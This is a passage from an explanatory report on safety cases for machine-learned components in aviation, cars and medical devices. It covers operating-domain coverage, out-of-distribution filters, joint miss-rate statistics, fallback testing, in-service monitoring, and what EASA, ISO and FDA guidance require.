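The safety case begins with the operating domain, because evidence about either layer applies only to the conditions that the developer tested. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of a learned component's domain. This is demanding, since ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, already give almost ten million combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for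 AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that developers describe scenarios outside the domain, so that the limits and fallbacks are clear.

The developer should then report each layer's false-alarm rates, miss rates and calibration by type of input, measured on data that was not used for training or for setting the thresholds. Independent testers should verify the model.

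To measure how often both layers fail together, the developer has to run them on the same dangerous inputs and count how many pass both. If none of 150 examples of a particular fault passes both layers, the developer can be 95% confident that the pair misses less than about 2% of such inputs. Showing that it misses less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples with no misses. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous, a joint miss rate of 2% lets through 20 dangerous inputs per million, while the 8.5% in the earlier example lets through 85.

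The hardest part is finding realistic near-OOD examples. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes withholding part of the training data to test for feature collapse. Another proposed test withholds combinations of conditions, so a model might learn from images of rain and images of night but none of a rainy night. A developer could use the same withheld data to count joint misses. That count is only a partial answer because a withheld disease, for example, may be easier to detect than the next unknown one.

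The developer should test the fallback under the conditions that cause rejections. Fog that makes a filter reject a car's camera images can also make it harder to stop safely at the roadside. A doctor who receives a scan rejected because of an unfamiliar disease may not recognise the disease either. The tests should also include many requests at once, which caused a backlog at Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

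Finally, the safety case needs a plan for monitoring the system in service. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its consequences and correct the cause. An alert may mean that an assumption in the safety case is no longer true, and the system may then need tighter limits until the developer has new evidence.

### What regulators require

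In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for something close to both layers. The system should be able to check that inputs stay within the learned component's domain, in both range and distribution. It should also give a level of confidence in the component's outputs and check that this stays within specified limits. The applicant should make sure the results of these checks are recorded. For images and language, where the limits of the domain are hard to monitor directly, EASA suggests OOD detection.

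None of these objectives sets a maximum miss rate, false-alarm rate or calibration error. Applicants define their own metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, based on the safety assessment of the whole system. Werner and colleagues add that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. This flexibility makes sense because a landing aid and a maintenance tool don't need the same detector. But a developer can't satisfy the guidance just by adding a detector with a good benchmark score, and has to justify the chosen numbers.

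EASA uses "operational design domain" only for the learned component and "operational domain" for the whole system, whereas the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system. The appropriate fallback depends on which domain has been left. If sun glare puts an image outside the component's domain while the aircraft is still within its own, another function should take over the component's task. If the aircraft leaves its operational domain, the system can no longer perform its intended function, so it needs alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

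For now, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Adding a filter and an uncertainty layer doesn't remove this restriction.

The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first part of a two-stage proposal according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version of its guidance, which extends to advanced automation with a remote or absent human, and took comments until August. Its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026), suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment, but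 again gives no limits. Industry groups are also preparing a standard for certifying AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026.

Standards for cars were similarly open-ended when Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed them in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian in an unusual pose. The version they reviewed gave no strict criteria for OOD inputs, adversarial examples or uncertainty. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles.

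In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes changes to be made after approval and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan would suit recalibrating a filter's threshold for new scanners, as long as it also defines when the scans have become too different for recalibration to be enough.
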